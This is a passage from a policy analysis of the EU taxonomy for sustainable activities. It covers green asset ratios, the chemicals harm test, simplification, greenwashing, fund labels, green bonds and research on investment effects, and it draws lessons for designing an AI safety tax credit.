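National figures are even less reliable. The Platform assigns investment to the country where a company has its headquarters, even if the company builds abroad. Aligned manufacturing investment fell by more than 40% in Spain, the Netherlands and Poland in 2025, but ECO reports that the Platform traced part of these falls to a change in how one large company reports.

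The Commission claims in its factsheet that companies "continue to see the Taxonomy as a valuable tool" for long-term investment. As evidence, it notes that 437 companies with some aligned investment in each of the past three years made up 90% of the 2024 total. But the law required those companies to report, and their figures show only that large investors in listed activities kept investing in them, as one would expect electricity companies to do with or without a taxonomy.

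### Banks' green asset ratios

A bank's green asset ratio is the share of its covered assets, mostly loans, that finances taxonomy-aligned activities. According to the European Commission, the average in 2024 was 2.8%, or €816 billion out of about €28 trillion. Eligible assets, which finance activities on the taxonomy's list, totalled €7.4 trillion, so about a ninth of them counted as aligned.

The ratio was low partly because the formula included loans to companies outside the reporting rules in the total but never counted them as green. A bank that lent to a small solar installer therefore lowered its ratio, and no bank could reach 100%. The Commission removed these loans from the total in new rules that banks could first use for their 2025 figures.

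Suppose a bank has €100 billion of covered assets, of which €30 billion are eligible and €3 billion aligned. Its ratio of aligned to covered assets is 3%. If the new rules take €50 billion of small-business loans, cash and derivatives out of the total, that ratio rises to 6% and the eligible share rises from 30% to 60%, even though the bank has made no new loans.

Stiefel, Bilican and colleagues (2026), in *EU Taxonomy Reporting 2026*, a study for the accounting firm PwC, examined 94 financial institutions in the year when banks could choose between the old and new rules. Banks using the old templates had an average ratio of 2.4% by turnover, while those using the new ones averaged 7.2%. They conclude that the increase comes from the change in reporting rules and not from a real change in what banks finance.

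The new formula probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Average eligibility was about twice as high under the new rules, while average alignment was three times as high. A smaller denominator alone would have raised both by roughly the same factor. The authors suggest that banks with greener loans had more to gain from switching. A third of the banks that switched also added loans they did not have to report.

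Few banks use these numbers to make business decisions. Stiefel and colleagues interviewed experts at nine large German banks and insurers, who all saw the taxonomy's potential but used it almost entirely for compliance. They complained of constant rule changes and a lack of interest from customers and markets. Only one bank had set a target for alignment, which was 100% for sectors such as solar and wind. But in the wider sample, about a third of institutions had increased their use of parts of the taxonomy in lending or risk management over the previous year.

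### Failing a test and failing to prove a pass

An eligible activity, like the invented company's dam, can fail to count as aligned either because it does real harm or because its owner cannot prove that it doesn't. *The new disclosure landscape*, a review of early reports by the consultancy ERM, points out that a company with 0% aligned turnover may have plenty of eligible turnover that it "cannot support" with proof.

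The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) states in its preamble that a company cannot report an activity as sustainable unless it can show that the activity meets every harm criterion. According to Miljö & Utveckling, the Commission believes that companies have reported considerably less alignment than they otherwise would have because they could not prove that they met all the criteria.

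Dutch banks have had the highest average green asset ratios in PwC's sample. Stiefel and colleagues think this is probably because energy performance certificates are easier to obtain in the Netherlands. If so, an equally efficient house elsewhere may not count toward a bank's ratio because the bank can't obtain its certificate.

No known dataset ranks the harm tests by how many activities fail them. The new summary template has columns for eligible and aligned shares but none for why an activity was not aligned. A study by the Austrian ministry BMLUK (2026) starts from companies' experience that the harm tests can be a barrier to alignment. It supports the general complaint but does not rank the tests.

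The best substitute is to look at which tests companies object to and which the Commission keeps rewriting. The chemicals test comes up most often, but some objections are very specific. Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2025), which represents German listed companies, asked the Commission to drop a requirement on the noise and rolling resistance of car tyres because existing law already covers them. That requirement could stop an electric car from counting as taxonomy-aligned because of its tyres. Companies would benefit from easier tests, so we can't tell from their complaints how many activities fail because they really are harmful.

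### The chemicals test

The chemicals test is part of the harm test for pollution and applies to activities in many sectors. An activity must not lead to the manufacture, sale or use of several groups of substances:

- long-lasting organic pollutants, mercury and gases that damage the ozone layer, with limited exceptions for some of them;
- substances that EU law restricts in electrical equipment, or under its main chemicals law, REACH, unless the company keeps to the permitted uses;
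- substances that the EU has officially identified as being "of very high concern" for at least 18 months, in concentrations above 0.1% by weight.

As an exception to the third rule, a company may use such a substance under controlled conditions if it has documented that no suitable alternative is on the market.

Until the Commission changed the test in 2025, the test also covered substances that had the same kinds of dangerous properties but were not on the official list. Compliance with this part was the hardest to prove. Chemical suppliers must tell customers about these substances when they sell them on their own or in a mixture, but not when the substances are inside a finished article, such as a cable or a seal.

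A company that makes doors for electric trains might buy a 50-gram rubber seal containing 0.15 grams, or 0.3% by weight, of a substance that may harm fertility. If the substance is on the official list, the supplier must disclose it, and the company can look for an alternative. Otherwise, the supplier doesn't have to disclose it. Under the old test, the company had to rule out such substances in every part it bought, even though suppliers didn't have to disclose the unlisted ones. An honest company would have reported the doors as not aligned, even if every seal was harmless.

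Cefic (2025), the chemical industry's lobby group, called the burden excessive, and ERT, a group of large industrial companies, said the taxonomy contradicted REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. The Commission granted one of Cefic's main requests by removing the rule on unlisted substances. Companies no longer need to assess thousands of substances as a result, according to Grant Thornton's *The European Commission adopts a new Delegated Act to simplify EU Taxonomy*. The Commission did not grant Cefic's request to allow restricted substances that a factory uses but that never reach the final product, and the test still covers "use".

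The change was reasonable because companies couldn't get the information the test required. But a company now passes even if its seals contain an unlisted harmful substance. The Commission could instead have required suppliers to disclose these substances in finished articles. That would have kept the protection, but it would have imposed costs on many suppliers that have nothing to do with the taxonomy.

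Leaving too much to companies' own judgement could be a problem. ESG Post's *Most EU chemicals firms sidestep hazardous substances disclosures, study finds* describes an analysis of chemical companies' general sustainability reports by the campaign group ChemSec. Several of Europe's largest chemical companies had concluded that hazardous substances were not relevant enough to include.

### The first simplification and the cost of compliance

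The easier chemicals test was part of Regulation 2026/73, which the Commission adopted in July 2025. The regulation has applied since 1 January 2026, although companies could still choose the old rules for their 2025 figures. Its best-known change lets companies skip assessing minor activities below a 10% threshold. They must still report the skipped amount separately and name the sectors involved, so that they cannot use the exemption to hide a harmful business.

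The Commission also shortened the templates, cutting the number of data points by about 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial firms, according to Mondaq. It removed the separate gas and nuclear tables, but companies must still report those activities in the general templates.

Bankers doubt that the work shrank nearly as much as the number of fields. Haufe's *EU-Taxonomie-Änderungen in Kraft getreten* (2026) quotes Andreas Gruber, head of sustainability at the German bank DKB, who says he has to do exactly the same calculations as before to fill in the remaining fields. This is plausible, because a bank that publishes only its total of aligned loans still has to check each loan to get the total.

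The threshold has not helped banks much either. Only four of the 68 banks in PwC's sample used it. A bank has to check every year that its minor loans are still below 10%, and Stiefel and colleagues note that assessing everything may be easier and cheaper. Financial firms can also opt out until the end of 2027 by stating that they claim no sustainable activities, but only four of the 94 institutions did so. Most have already built the systems and seem to prefer to keep using them rather than explain why they stopped.

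Exemptions save more work when they remove a whole calculation. VINCI did not assess any of its €3.3 billion of operating expenditure, saying it was not material to its business model. Deutsches Aktieninstitut (2025) wanted to abolish the operating expenditure measure, arguing that it is cumbersome to calculate and adds little for investors.

Most of this evidence describes the work involved rather than the money spent, so it cannot show whether the taxonomy is worth its cost. It does suggest that the number of data points is a poor measure of the burden. If a government cut an AI safety tax form from ten pages to one but still required the same tests to support each answer, claimants would save very little work.

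### The second simplification

On 26 November 2026 the Commission adopted two further acts, which change the criteria themselves. Companies will find several harm tests easier to prove:

- For water, a company can rely on valid environmental permits, registrations or notifications to the authorities.
- For biodiversity, the general requirement for an environmental impact assessment applies only to activities that EU law already subjects to one.
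- For chemicals, the Commission dropped the criteria for some transport and service activities because companies don't always know which chemicals they contain.

According to Mondaq, the March draft set an order for the evidence a company could use for the water test. The company would use an environmental impact assessment if the law required one, a permit if it did not, and a registration or notification if the activity needed neither. This last option is weak evidence because a notification may only mean that the company sent in a form, whereas an authority has usually looked at a project before granting a permit.

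Parliament and Council are still examining the acts, and their deadline to object should fall around March 2027, or May if they extend it. The start date of 1 January 2028 is a year later than in the draft environmental criteria, according to Průmyslová ekologie's *Evropská komise navrhuje úpravy taxonomie EU*. The delay should help companies. Germany's accounting standards body, the DRSC (2026), had asked for a phased or deferred assessment because changes late in a reporting year would leave companies little time to adapt.

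The European Commission says it has simplified the climate criteria without lowering their ambition. In its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026), it said it had made no significant changes to the emissions thresholds. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes only refinements of existing policy. It also admitted that the evidence from industry was uneven and that many companies struggled to turn their complaints into precise proposals.

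Critics disagree about whether the changes loosened or tightened the criteria. Mondaq says the draft loosened the forestry criteria, for example by giving owners longer to arrange audits. Banks complained that the draft made the criteria for buildings stricter. Stiefel and colleagues warned that it would require a life-cycle emissions calculation for every building completed after 2020, years before EU law requires one for all new buildings. They said many buildings would lose their aligned status for lack of data. They also report that the finance industry expected the draft to solve few practical problems and create some new ones. Environmental groups are not known to have published a detailed response to the adopted text.

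The Commission's claim is more convincing for numerical limits, such as grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, than for the harm tests. A company that can pass a harm test with a permit it needed anyway gets credit for obeying the law, which is also a weakness of the bioenergy criteria. Dropping the chemicals criteria for a bus operator lowers the requirements on that operator, however good the reason. The Commission may still have made the right trade-off, because a strict test gives little protection if few companies can document that they meet it.

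The new criteria will also make the figures harder to compare. Aligned shares could change in 2028 without any change in what companies do, as banks' ratios did in 2025.

### Proof and the tax credit

The most useful lesson for a tax credit is that a test excludes good work, just as a stricter one would, if honest claimants cannot document that they pass it. Suppose 100 companies do safety research that deserves support, but 40 of them lack the required documents. Only 60 get the credit, the same number as if 40 had failed a stricter test. The stricter test might at least exclude the weakest research, while the paperwork would tend to exclude the companies with the fewest compliance staff, which in AI would often be small laboratories.

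The case of the train doors has a close parallel in AI, where many small companies adapt a model that a larger developer has trained. If the credit required proof that the original training data contained no instructions for making weapons, a small company could provide it only if the developer chose to help. For each criterion, drafters should therefore ask who holds the evidence and whether that party has to hand it over.

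The Commission's remedy of accepting existing documents as proof would be riskier for AI, because it would let developers certify their own work. An environmental permit comes from an authority that could have refused it. AI developers have few such permits, and their documents are mostly safety policies and test reports that they wrote themselves.

An official list of AI safety activities could at least avoid the gap in the taxonomy's data if the tax authority recorded which criterion each refused claim did not meet, and whether the work itself failed or the claimant only lacked proof. Officials would then know within a year or two which criteria to tighten and which to make easier to document.

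## Studies of greenwashing and investment

EU lawmakers wanted the taxonomy to make green claims more truthful and to move money towards green activities. The totals in company reports can't show whether it did either. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing loans, shares and companies, while supervisors have examined the green labels that fund managers use.

### Three kinds of greenwashing

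An official list can fail to prevent greenwashing in three ways:

- A company claims that an activity meets the tests when it doesn't. For example, it might report a building as taxonomy-aligned although the building misses the energy limit.
- A company makes a true claim about an activity that should not be on the list. Critics would put gas plants here.
- A company or fund makes a green claim without using the list. A fund might call itself climate-friendly by criteria that its own manager chose.

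An auditor can catch the false claim about the building, but would have to confirm the claim about the gas plant because the plant meets the criteria. Only better criteria would prevent that claim. The fund manager's claim involves neither the criteria nor the list, so preventing it requires a separate law on the use of words such as "green".

A tax credit for AI safety could fail in the same ways. A developer could claim the credit for red-teaming it never did. It could honestly claim it for alignment training that mainly made its chatbot more popular, which is close to safetywashing. Or it could advertise its product as safe without ever applying for the credit. A tax inspector would mostly look for claims for work that was never done.

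No known study has measured how common each kind of greenwashing is in the EU. The clearest evidence is about investment funds, many of which made green claims that had little to do with the taxonomy.

### Fund labels

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation of 2019 sorts funds into groups named after its articles. An Article 9 fund has sustainable investment as its objective. An Article 8 fund promotes environmental or social characteristics, and an Article 6 fund does neither. Lawmakers meant the articles to determine what a fund must disclose, but fund companies soon used "Article 8" and "Article 9" as marks of quality.

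Neither label requires any taxonomy alignment. The 2019 law has its own, looser definition of a sustainable investment and lets fund managers decide much of how to apply it. An Article 9 fund with an environmental objective must disclose its taxonomy-aligned share, but that share can be 0%.

The two methods can give different results for the same shares. If a fund puts €10 million into a company with 30% aligned turnover, €3 million of the holding counts as aligned under the taxonomy. A manager who judges whole companies as pass or fail can count all €10 million as sustainable.

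In 2021 the Commission said that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from items such as cash. In the last quarter of 2022, just before more detailed disclosure rules took effect, managers moved about 300 funds from Article 9 to Article 8. They had probably labelled many of these funds too generously before, since the funds' holdings had not suddenly become less green. Some managers may have been cautious about an unclear definition, and a few later moved funds back.

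Fund names were also a problem. According to ciferi, an online glossary for auditors, ESMA found that 14% of mainstream EU funds used words related to environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues in their names, up from 3% in 2013. Under ESMA's naming guidelines, which have applied to existing funds since May 2025, a fund with such a name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its environmental or social aims.

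A fund with an environmental name must also exclude certain companies, including those that earn at least half their revenue from generating electricity with emissions above 100 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. ESMA took this exclusion from the EU's rules on climate benchmarks, not from the taxonomy. A fund with "climate" in its name could therefore have to exclude a utility that earned most of its revenue from taxonomy-aligned gas plants.

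Brühl, an economist in Frankfurt, raised the idea of requiring a minimum taxonomy-aligned share before anyone can market a financial product as green. That would tie the label to the taxonomy, but the minimum is hard to choose. On average, only about 11% of companies' turnover was aligned in 2024, so a minimum of 50% would exclude nearly every broad fund, while a minimum of 5% would mean little.

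In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the current system with three categories, for sustainable, transition and basic ESG funds. At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to fit its category. A sustainable or transition fund could instead qualify with a taxonomy-aligned share of 15%, provided it also made the required exclusions. Parliament and the Council had to agree to the proposal.

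A separate law, Directive 2024/825, bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" in consumer advertising unless the seller has recognised proof. National authorities have had to enforce the ban only since 27 September 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works. An AI safety list would need a similar rule if lawmakers wanted it to restrain advertising as well as tax claims.

### European Green Bonds

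The European Green Bond label depends much more directly on the taxonomy. In *ESG Disclosure and Green Investment in the EU*, a review for the Dutch central bank, Levels (2026) explains that an issuer must spend all the proceeds on activities that meet the taxonomy's criteria. However, up to 15% can go to activities for which the Commission has not yet written detailed criteria.

The issuer also needs an outside reviewer, whom ESMA supervises. Before the sale, the reviewer checks the issuer's plan for the money. Once the issuer has allocated all of it, a reviewer checks the report on where it went, because an issuer that planned to build a wind farm may not have built it. However, the issuer chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has some reason to be lenient.

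Issuers sold about €60 billion of these bonds between December 2024 and 7 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times, they sold €21 billion in 2025 and €39 billion in about the first nine months of 2026. The label is becoming more popular, but the total is small compared with the more than €1.2 trillion of taxonomy-aligned investment that companies have reported since 2021.

The bonds also needn't fund anything new, since an issuer can use the proceeds to refinance a wind farm it already owns. The standard is voluntary, so a company whose projects would fail the review can still sell an ordinary "green bond" under looser private rules. The label may therefore identify good projects without improving or removing bad ones.

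Cheaper loans would give companies a reason to seek the label. Studies have found mixed evidence on whether investors accept lower interest on green bonds in general. Levels cites early evidence that the taxonomy is associated with lower borrowing costs for the greenest issuers. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the taxonomy lowered those costs.

### Who checks the claims

The EU uses several levels of checking, and they offer quite different protection.

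| Check | Who does it | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company believes it meets the tests |
| Limited assurance | An auditor | The auditor noticed nothing to suggest a serious error |
| Reasonable assurance | An auditor | After fuller testing, the auditor believes the figures are right in all important respects |
| Green bond review | A supervised reviewer | The planned or actual spending fits the bond rules |

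At first, the EU did not require outside checks of the taxonomy figures that companies reported. KPMG notes that the newer reporting directive requires assurance, but only once a member state has written it into national law. The standard is limited assurance, in which auditors mostly ask questions, compare figures and look for anything odd. They test far fewer documents than they would for reasonable assurance. The EU had planned to move to this stricter standard later, but dropped the plan.

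In a survey covering 20 European countries, the accounting firm EY found that 86% of companies had some assurance for their 2024 figures. Auditors exposed gaps in the records behind those figures, and many companies weren't prepared for how much evidence the auditors wanted. Some companies responded by reporting more cautiously.

EY's finding is believable, although EY sells assurance and so has an interest in showing that assurance matters. EY does not separate companies that dropped false claims from those that dropped true claims they couldn't document, and there is no known count of the errors auditors caught or missed. There is therefore very little data to support the claim that assurance has reduced greenwashing.

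A tax authority could collect this data fairly easily. The US Internal Revenue Service already audits random samples of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. If it examined 200 randomly chosen claims for an AI safety credit and found that 30 were false, it could estimate that about 15% of all claims were false. Auditing only suspicious claims would recover more money per audit but reveal much less about the overall error rate.

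### Disagreement between data vendors

Investors often buy estimates of taxonomy alignment from data vendors, particularly for companies that don't have to report. In late 2021, researchers linked to the Platform on Sustainable Finance asked dozens of vendors for figures on the same 200 companies. Nine replied, including Bloomberg, Moody's and MSCI.

The vendors disagreed even about eligibility, which should be easy to judge because it only requires matching a company's business to the list. For about half the companies, one vendor put eligible revenue at 100% and another put it at 0%. Correlations between pairs of vendors' figures ranged from 0.04 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Only four vendors had figures for aligned revenue, and their averages ranged from 0.1% to 5.4%.

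The survey took place before companies had to publish their own figures, so vendors probably agree more now. But PwC (2025) found that financial institutions still used many different methods in their official reports, which made their figures hard to compare.

Private ESG ratings score a company's general performance, usually without reference to the EU taxonomy. Dumrose, Eckert and Rink (2022), in *Disaggregating confusion?*, tested whether four agencies' environmental ratings still agreed with the taxonomy. They used vendor data on about 1,800 companies and calculated what share of each company's revenue from taxonomy-listed activities met the criteria for a substantial contribution to climate change mitigation. A company with €40 million of revenue from listed activities, €15 million of which met these criteria, would score 37.5%.

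After allowing for size, region and industry, there was a small positive link between companies' scores on the taxonomy measure and their ratings from three of the four agencies. A company that scored 10 percentage points higher on the taxonomy measure had an MSCI rating about one point higher on a 100-point scale. Being based in the EU was associated with nine extra points, almost as many as the roughly ten associated with going from meeting none of the criteria to meeting all of them.

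The low agreement may arise because the ratings miss real environmental differences, or because they measure matters that the climate criteria leave out, such as waste and water use. The study can't show which explanation is correct. It suggests that the taxonomy could bring the agencies' ratings closer together, but it used data from only one point in time and so couldn't test whether that happened.

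Vendors' disagreements also affect the research on finance, because most of it uses their estimates. Random errors in these estimates would tend to hide a real link between green business and cheap finance. Systematic errors could make a false link appear, for instance if a vendor rated well-run companies as greener because they published more information.

### Loan prices before the taxonomy

Sautner, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The EU Taxonomy and the Syndicated Loan Market*, examined 14,428 loans made jointly by groups of banks to companies in 35 countries. They used a vendor's estimate of how much of each borrower's revenue came from activities that the taxonomy would later list. They compared the loans' interest margins, allowing for the borrower's size, profits and debts and for the terms of the loan.

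Borrowers with a larger share of revenue from listed activities paid slightly lower interest margins on their loans. An increase of about 38 percentage points in that share was associated with a margin about 5 basis points (0.05 percentage points) lower, which saves about €50,000 a year on a €100 million loan. The discount was about 3% of the average margin of 159 basis points.

The loans date from 2005 to 2018, and the Commission adopted the first criteria in 2021, so the taxonomy can't have caused the discount. Sautner and colleagues conclude that banks were already rewarding the activities the taxonomy would later list, either because these borrowers faced less climate risk or because some banks preferred green lending. If they are right, the list may have added little, since banks already had much of the information. The discount also existed outside the EU, but it was about half as large.

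The vendor's data cover only eligible revenue, so banks may give a larger discount for revenue that passes every test. The measure also leaves out much of the list, because it covers only what the study calls "transitional" activities, meaning those that reduce a company's own climate risk. These include using solar power, which the regulation does not class as transitional.

For enabling activities, such as making solar panels, the researchers found no significant discount. This result is discouraging for AI safety because most safety research would count as enabling. A bank may reward a borrower for reducing the borrower's own risk, but it has less reason to reward one for reducing risks to everyone else.

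Sautner and colleagues also looked at disputed industries such as natural gas and motor vehicles, where the discount was larger, about 15 basis points. They suggest that lenders broadly agreed with how the taxonomy classifies these industries, but they had only 844 such loans and warn that their grouping may be too broad. Banks might also have charged these borrowers less because they thought them likely to repay, so a low interest rate is weak evidence that an activity deserves its green label.

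### Share returns and valuations

*Revenue alignment with the EU taxonomy regulation in developed markets* (Bassen, Kordsachia and colleagues, 2024) found that shares in companies with more taxonomy-aligned revenue earned higher returns. Ordinary ESG ratings couldn't explain the difference, which grew when investors were paying more attention. The alignment figures were again estimates, this time from the index provider FTSE Russell (University of Hamburg, 2025).

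A higher return on green shares is easy to misread. Suppose a green company's share pays €5 a year and investors want a 10% return, so they pay €50 for it. If they come to like green companies and accept 8%, the price rises to €62.50. Existing shareholders gain 25%, the company can raise more money from each new share, and later buyers earn only 8%. A temporary burst of high returns therefore fits the EU's aim of making capital cheaper for green companies. A permanently higher return would mean that they pay more for capital, contrary to that aim.

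Bassen and colleagues favour the first reading, that investors were already moving money to aligned companies. Their best evidence is that unusual share price movements around the regulation's publication in June 2020 varied with companies' estimated alignment. This is more direct evidence of the taxonomy's effect than a long-run average is. But EU governments were also negotiating a large recovery fund that summer, with money set aside for climate projects, and this could have raised many of the same share prices.

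Companies' self-reported figures give less reason to expect a premium. Cheema-Fox, Czasonis and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate alignment with the EU taxonomy for sustainable activities*, studied the disclosures of large European companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index. In the version published by the financial group State Street, more aligned companies differed little from their peers in valuation, profit margins or past growth. If investors had bid up aligned shares, those companies would probably have had higher valuations. However, the disclosures came from the first year of alignment reporting, so investors had had little time to react.

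The evidence from later changes to the list is also unclear. Share prices showed no significant overall reaction to the 2022 amendment that added gas and nuclear power. In the three days after a draft of the 2023 amendment leaked, affected shares fell by about 2.4% more than expected. If a place on the list were simply valuable to a company, its shares should have risen. Investors may have worried about the cost of reporting, or about something else that happened that week.

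In *The Green Transition*, Klausmann, Krueger and Matos (2025) measured revenue from green products at listed companies worldwide. They found only modest evidence of extra share returns after the Paris Agreement. Green revenue grew faster in those years, partly because innovative American companies turned green patents into sales. The United States had no equivalent of the taxonomy, so growth in green business is poor evidence that a country needs an official list.

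### Whether companies invested more

The loan discount, the long-run share premium and the link with ESG ratings are all correlations, so they do not establish that the taxonomy caused the differences between greener companies and others.

The study that comes closest to isolating the taxonomy's effect covers 130,918 companies in all 27 member states. It compares how investment changed after 2019 at taxonomy-eligible companies and at other companies. If investment rose by 10% at eligible companies and by 8% at the rest, the taxonomy's estimated effect would be the extra two percentage points. The study found no increase in investment from the taxonomy itself. Company size and uncertainty about eligibility explained much more of the variation.

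This study provides better evidence of causation than the others, but it has serious weaknesses. The comparison may start too early, because 2019 came before the regulation, the first criteria and the first company reports. The pandemic then hit some industries much harder than others. Most of the companies were also too small to have to report, and some eligible companies met none of the tests. The result makes a large early effect unlikely but does not rule out a smaller or later one.

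Evidence on investors is similarly thin. *Does the EU Taxonomy Regulation Nudge Investors?*, a preprint on STOXX Europe 600 companies in 2021 and 2022, links taxonomy disclosures to ownership by mutual funds but concludes that the effects differ from what policymakers intended. Levels reviewed 99 European studies of sustainability disclosure and capital markets, 56 of which used ESG ratings as a proxy for what companies disclosed or did. She calls the evidence on the EU's mandatory rules "limited and incomplete". The early signs that investment shifted relate mainly to the older reporting directive and the fund disclosure law, and the law's labels hardly depended on the taxonomy.

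Even if investors move their money, companies may not change. Investors who have signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment own about a third of the world's listed shares. Companies in which they hold larger stakes have improved their ESG ratings, but there is no evidence that these companies have cut emissions faster. The investors tend to hold companies that are already fairly clean, so they have less influence over the most polluting ones. These findings are also correlational, but they are a reason not to treat greener portfolios as proof that the economy is polluting less.

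Some effects may occur inside companies before they appear in investment figures. In interviews about the first years of taxonomy reporting, every respondent said the new rules had started internal discussions about the company's sustainability strategy. This is plausible, but discussing strategy costs a company much less than building a factory, and people who work on sustainability reports may overestimate their influence.

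If a government introducing an AI safety credit had too little money for every eligible applicant in the first year, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how much the winners and losers spent on listed work. This would give a much better estimate of the credit's effect than researchers have for the taxonomy. The losers would object, however, and a few very large developers could still distort the averages. The comparison would also measure spending rather than safety, and it would need checks on relabelling.

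## Official lists in other countries and for social goals

HM Treasury's *UK Green Taxonomy Consultation* of November 2024 counted about 20 jurisdictions with an officially endorsed taxonomy of green activities and about 30 more considering one. These taxonomies differ in design, so comparing them can suggest what effects a design has. The comparison can't prove those effects, because the countries' laws, banks and politics also differ.

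### Naming projects and grading them

China's catalogue of projects that green bonds can finance mostly names eligible projects and sets few thresholds. Banks can use it easily because they only have to check whether a project fits a description. But a polluting project can also qualify if it fits one. The catalogue included "clean coal" until the Chinese authorities removed it in 2021. A numerical test like the EU's 100-gram limit would have excluded an ordinary coal plant, which emits about nine times that amount, even if its owner called it clean.

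Like China's list, the American AI proposal identifies its eight areas only by name. "Responsible scaling research" could get onto such a list as easily as clean coal got onto China's, though the Chinese case also shows that a government can correct the list by deleting an entry.

The Singapore-Asia taxonomy grades activities as green, amber or red. Amber is for activities that are not green yet, and it comes with conditions and end dates. The EU's transitional category has a similar purpose but no label of its own. A separate colour makes it clearer that an activity is not yet green, and it would have given some members of the Platform on Sustainable Finance the extra category they wanted for gas.

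An amber category probably wouldn't have ended the dispute, however. Germany objected to the intermediate targets in the draft gas criteria, and an amber category needs conditions of that kind. The owner of an amber plant would also have a strong reason to ask for a later end date. This is a guess based on the EU's experience, not a finding about Singapore. A tax credit would need different rates for green and amber work. If green work earned 25% and amber work 10%, a developer spending $40 million would gain $6 million by having its work classed as green rather than amber, so it would argue about that boundary instead.

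### Britain's decision not to have a list

The British government promised a green taxonomy in its 2023 Green Finance Strategy and expected to consult on it that autumn, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. A new government opened the consultation in November 2024 and asked the more basic question of whether a taxonomy would add anything to the policies Britain already had.

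The UK's consultation on a green taxonomy drew 150 responses. HM Treasury counted 59 from financial services and 25 from energy and nuclear companies, but only nine from academics, NGOs, charities and trade unions combined. The law firm CMS reports in *UK Green Taxonomy plans dropped* that 45% of responses were positive and 55% were mixed or negative. Because the 55% includes mixed responses, it doesn't show that most respondents opposed a taxonomy.

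UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, warned that data gaps and differences in method make banks' taxonomy figures hard to compare. *UK Green Taxonomy Consultation Response*, from the climate think tank E3G, suggested that other policies, such as sector roadmaps, might work better. The accountants' body ICAEW was more supportive, and its *UK Green Taxonomy* (2025) backed a simple list that took account of the EU's difficulties.

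The UK government dropped its plan for a green taxonomy on 15 July 2025. HM Treasury's *UK Green Taxonomy* concluded that a taxonomy "would not be the most effective tool" for the green transition and that respondents gave other policies higher priority. According to Proskauer's *UK Green Taxonomy shelved as transition plans take centre stage*, the government turned instead to company reporting standards and transition plans, in which companies explain how they will cut their emissions.

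Britain never ran a taxonomy, so this isn't evidence that one would have failed there. Many of the respondents would also have had to do the reporting themselves. But the government was right to ask what the list was for before anyone wrote hundreds of pages of criteria. E3G made the same point, calling the intended use the most important factor in the design.

A government that doubted it could define AI safety well would have to give up on a tax credit and fund the work another way, such as through grants to projects that a panel picks one by one.

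### The EU's plan for a social taxonomy

The EU's social taxonomy, which was never finished, is the closest precedent for an AI safety list. It would have listed activities that do substantial good for people. Its drafters had no common unit of measurement such as grams of carbon dioxide, and AI safety lacks one too.

A subgroup of the Platform began work in October 2020. The Platform on Sustainable Finance's *Final Report by Subgroup 4* (2022) proposed three objectives, one for each group of people that a business affects:

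- decent work, for a company's own staff and for workers in its supply chain;
- adequate living standards and wellbeing for the people who use its products;
- inclusive and sustainable communities and societies.

Each objective has sub-objectives, such as living wages, access to housing and respect for land rights. The rest follows the environmental taxonomy, with tests for contribution and harm, minimum safeguards, and enabling activities such as auditing working conditions in other companies' factories.

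The subgroup received 268 responses to its draft. Of the respondents, 78% saw at least one merit in the idea and 83% had at least one concern, so at least 61% fell into both groups. The most common concern was paperwork (58%), followed by interference with national law and with the freedom of unions and employers to settle matters themselves (45%).

### Separating extra benefit from ordinary business

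Most economic activity does some damage to the environment, so an activity that does very little stands out. But nearly every company provides social benefits by creating jobs, paying taxes and selling something people want. A list that rewarded all these benefits would cover most of the economy.

The Platform therefore wanted to count only additional benefits. A drug company would get no credit for making drugs, but it might get some for making them affordable to people who otherwise couldn't buy them. Ordinary retail banking would not count, but very small loans to poor borrowers could. Work to reduce harm would have to go beyond both normal practice and what the law requires.

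An AI safety list needs the same distinction, because every developer does some testing before it sells a product. But a baseline set by law can favour a company that does less. Suppose the minimum wage is €12 an hour in one country and €15 in another with similar living costs. A company paying €14 in the first country exceeds the legal minimum, while a company paying €15 in the second only meets it, even though its workers earn more.

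In AI, a developer would lose the credit for dangerous-capability tests as soon as its government made them compulsory. Taxpayers would not have to reward developers just for complying with the law, but developers would have a new reason to oppose the requirement.

### Human rights in place of science

The Platform accepted that social science cannot set targets as climate science can. It instead based the social taxonomy on international agreements, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Labour Organisation's core conventions. It argued that such norms gain authority from long negotiation among many parties, so the objectives were "by no means" subjective.

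Drawing on human rights agreements is a good way to choose objectives, but it helps much less with setting thresholds. The agreements mostly set out the minimum that everyone is owed, while a substantial contribution has to go well beyond the minimum. The subgroup ran into this problem with child labour. The law already forbids it, so it is hard to say what a company would have to do to contribute substantially to ending it, and the subgroup left the question to later experts.

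The sketched criterion for housing is the clearest example of a missing threshold. Flats would have to be at least "x %" cheaper than the regional average, but the drafters did not fill in the x. If the average rent is €1,000 a month, an x of 5 allows rents up to €950 and an x of 30 allows rents up to €700, so a landlord charging €800 would meet only the first threshold. Rents are easy to measure, so better data wouldn't settle which x to use. The drafters needed a reason to prefer one number, and they couldn't get it from the right to housing.

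They had a little more information to work with on wages. They mentioned 60% of the median wage as one way to calculate a living wage, which would be €1,500 a month where the median is €2,500. Yet their sample criterion mainly requires a target with a deadline and a description of how the company sets decent wages, so a company could meet much of it with a promise.

The subgroup also wanted every sub-objective to be equally demanding. Nobody could have checked this, because there is no way to tell whether a 10% discount on rent is as ambitious as a 10% rise in wages. The environmental taxonomy has the same problem when comparing goals such as climate and biodiversity, but within climate change mitigation officials can at least compare tonnes of carbon dioxide. The problem would be worse for AI safety than for either the social or the environmental taxonomy, because AI safety has no such common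 unit and nothing as widely accepted as the human rights treaties.

### Indicators that can point both ways

The most reusable part of the proposal is a list of checks for any indicator used in a criterion. The indicator should be precise, cheap enough to collect, unlikely to reward the wrong behaviour, and a good proxy for the objective. For example, the share of women on a company's board is a fair measure of the board's diversity but a poor measure of whether the company discriminates against its staff.

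An indicator must also have a clear direction. The Platform gives the example of complaints from workers. Many complaints could mean that conditions are bad or that workers trust the complaints system enough to use it, and a low number is just as ambiguous.

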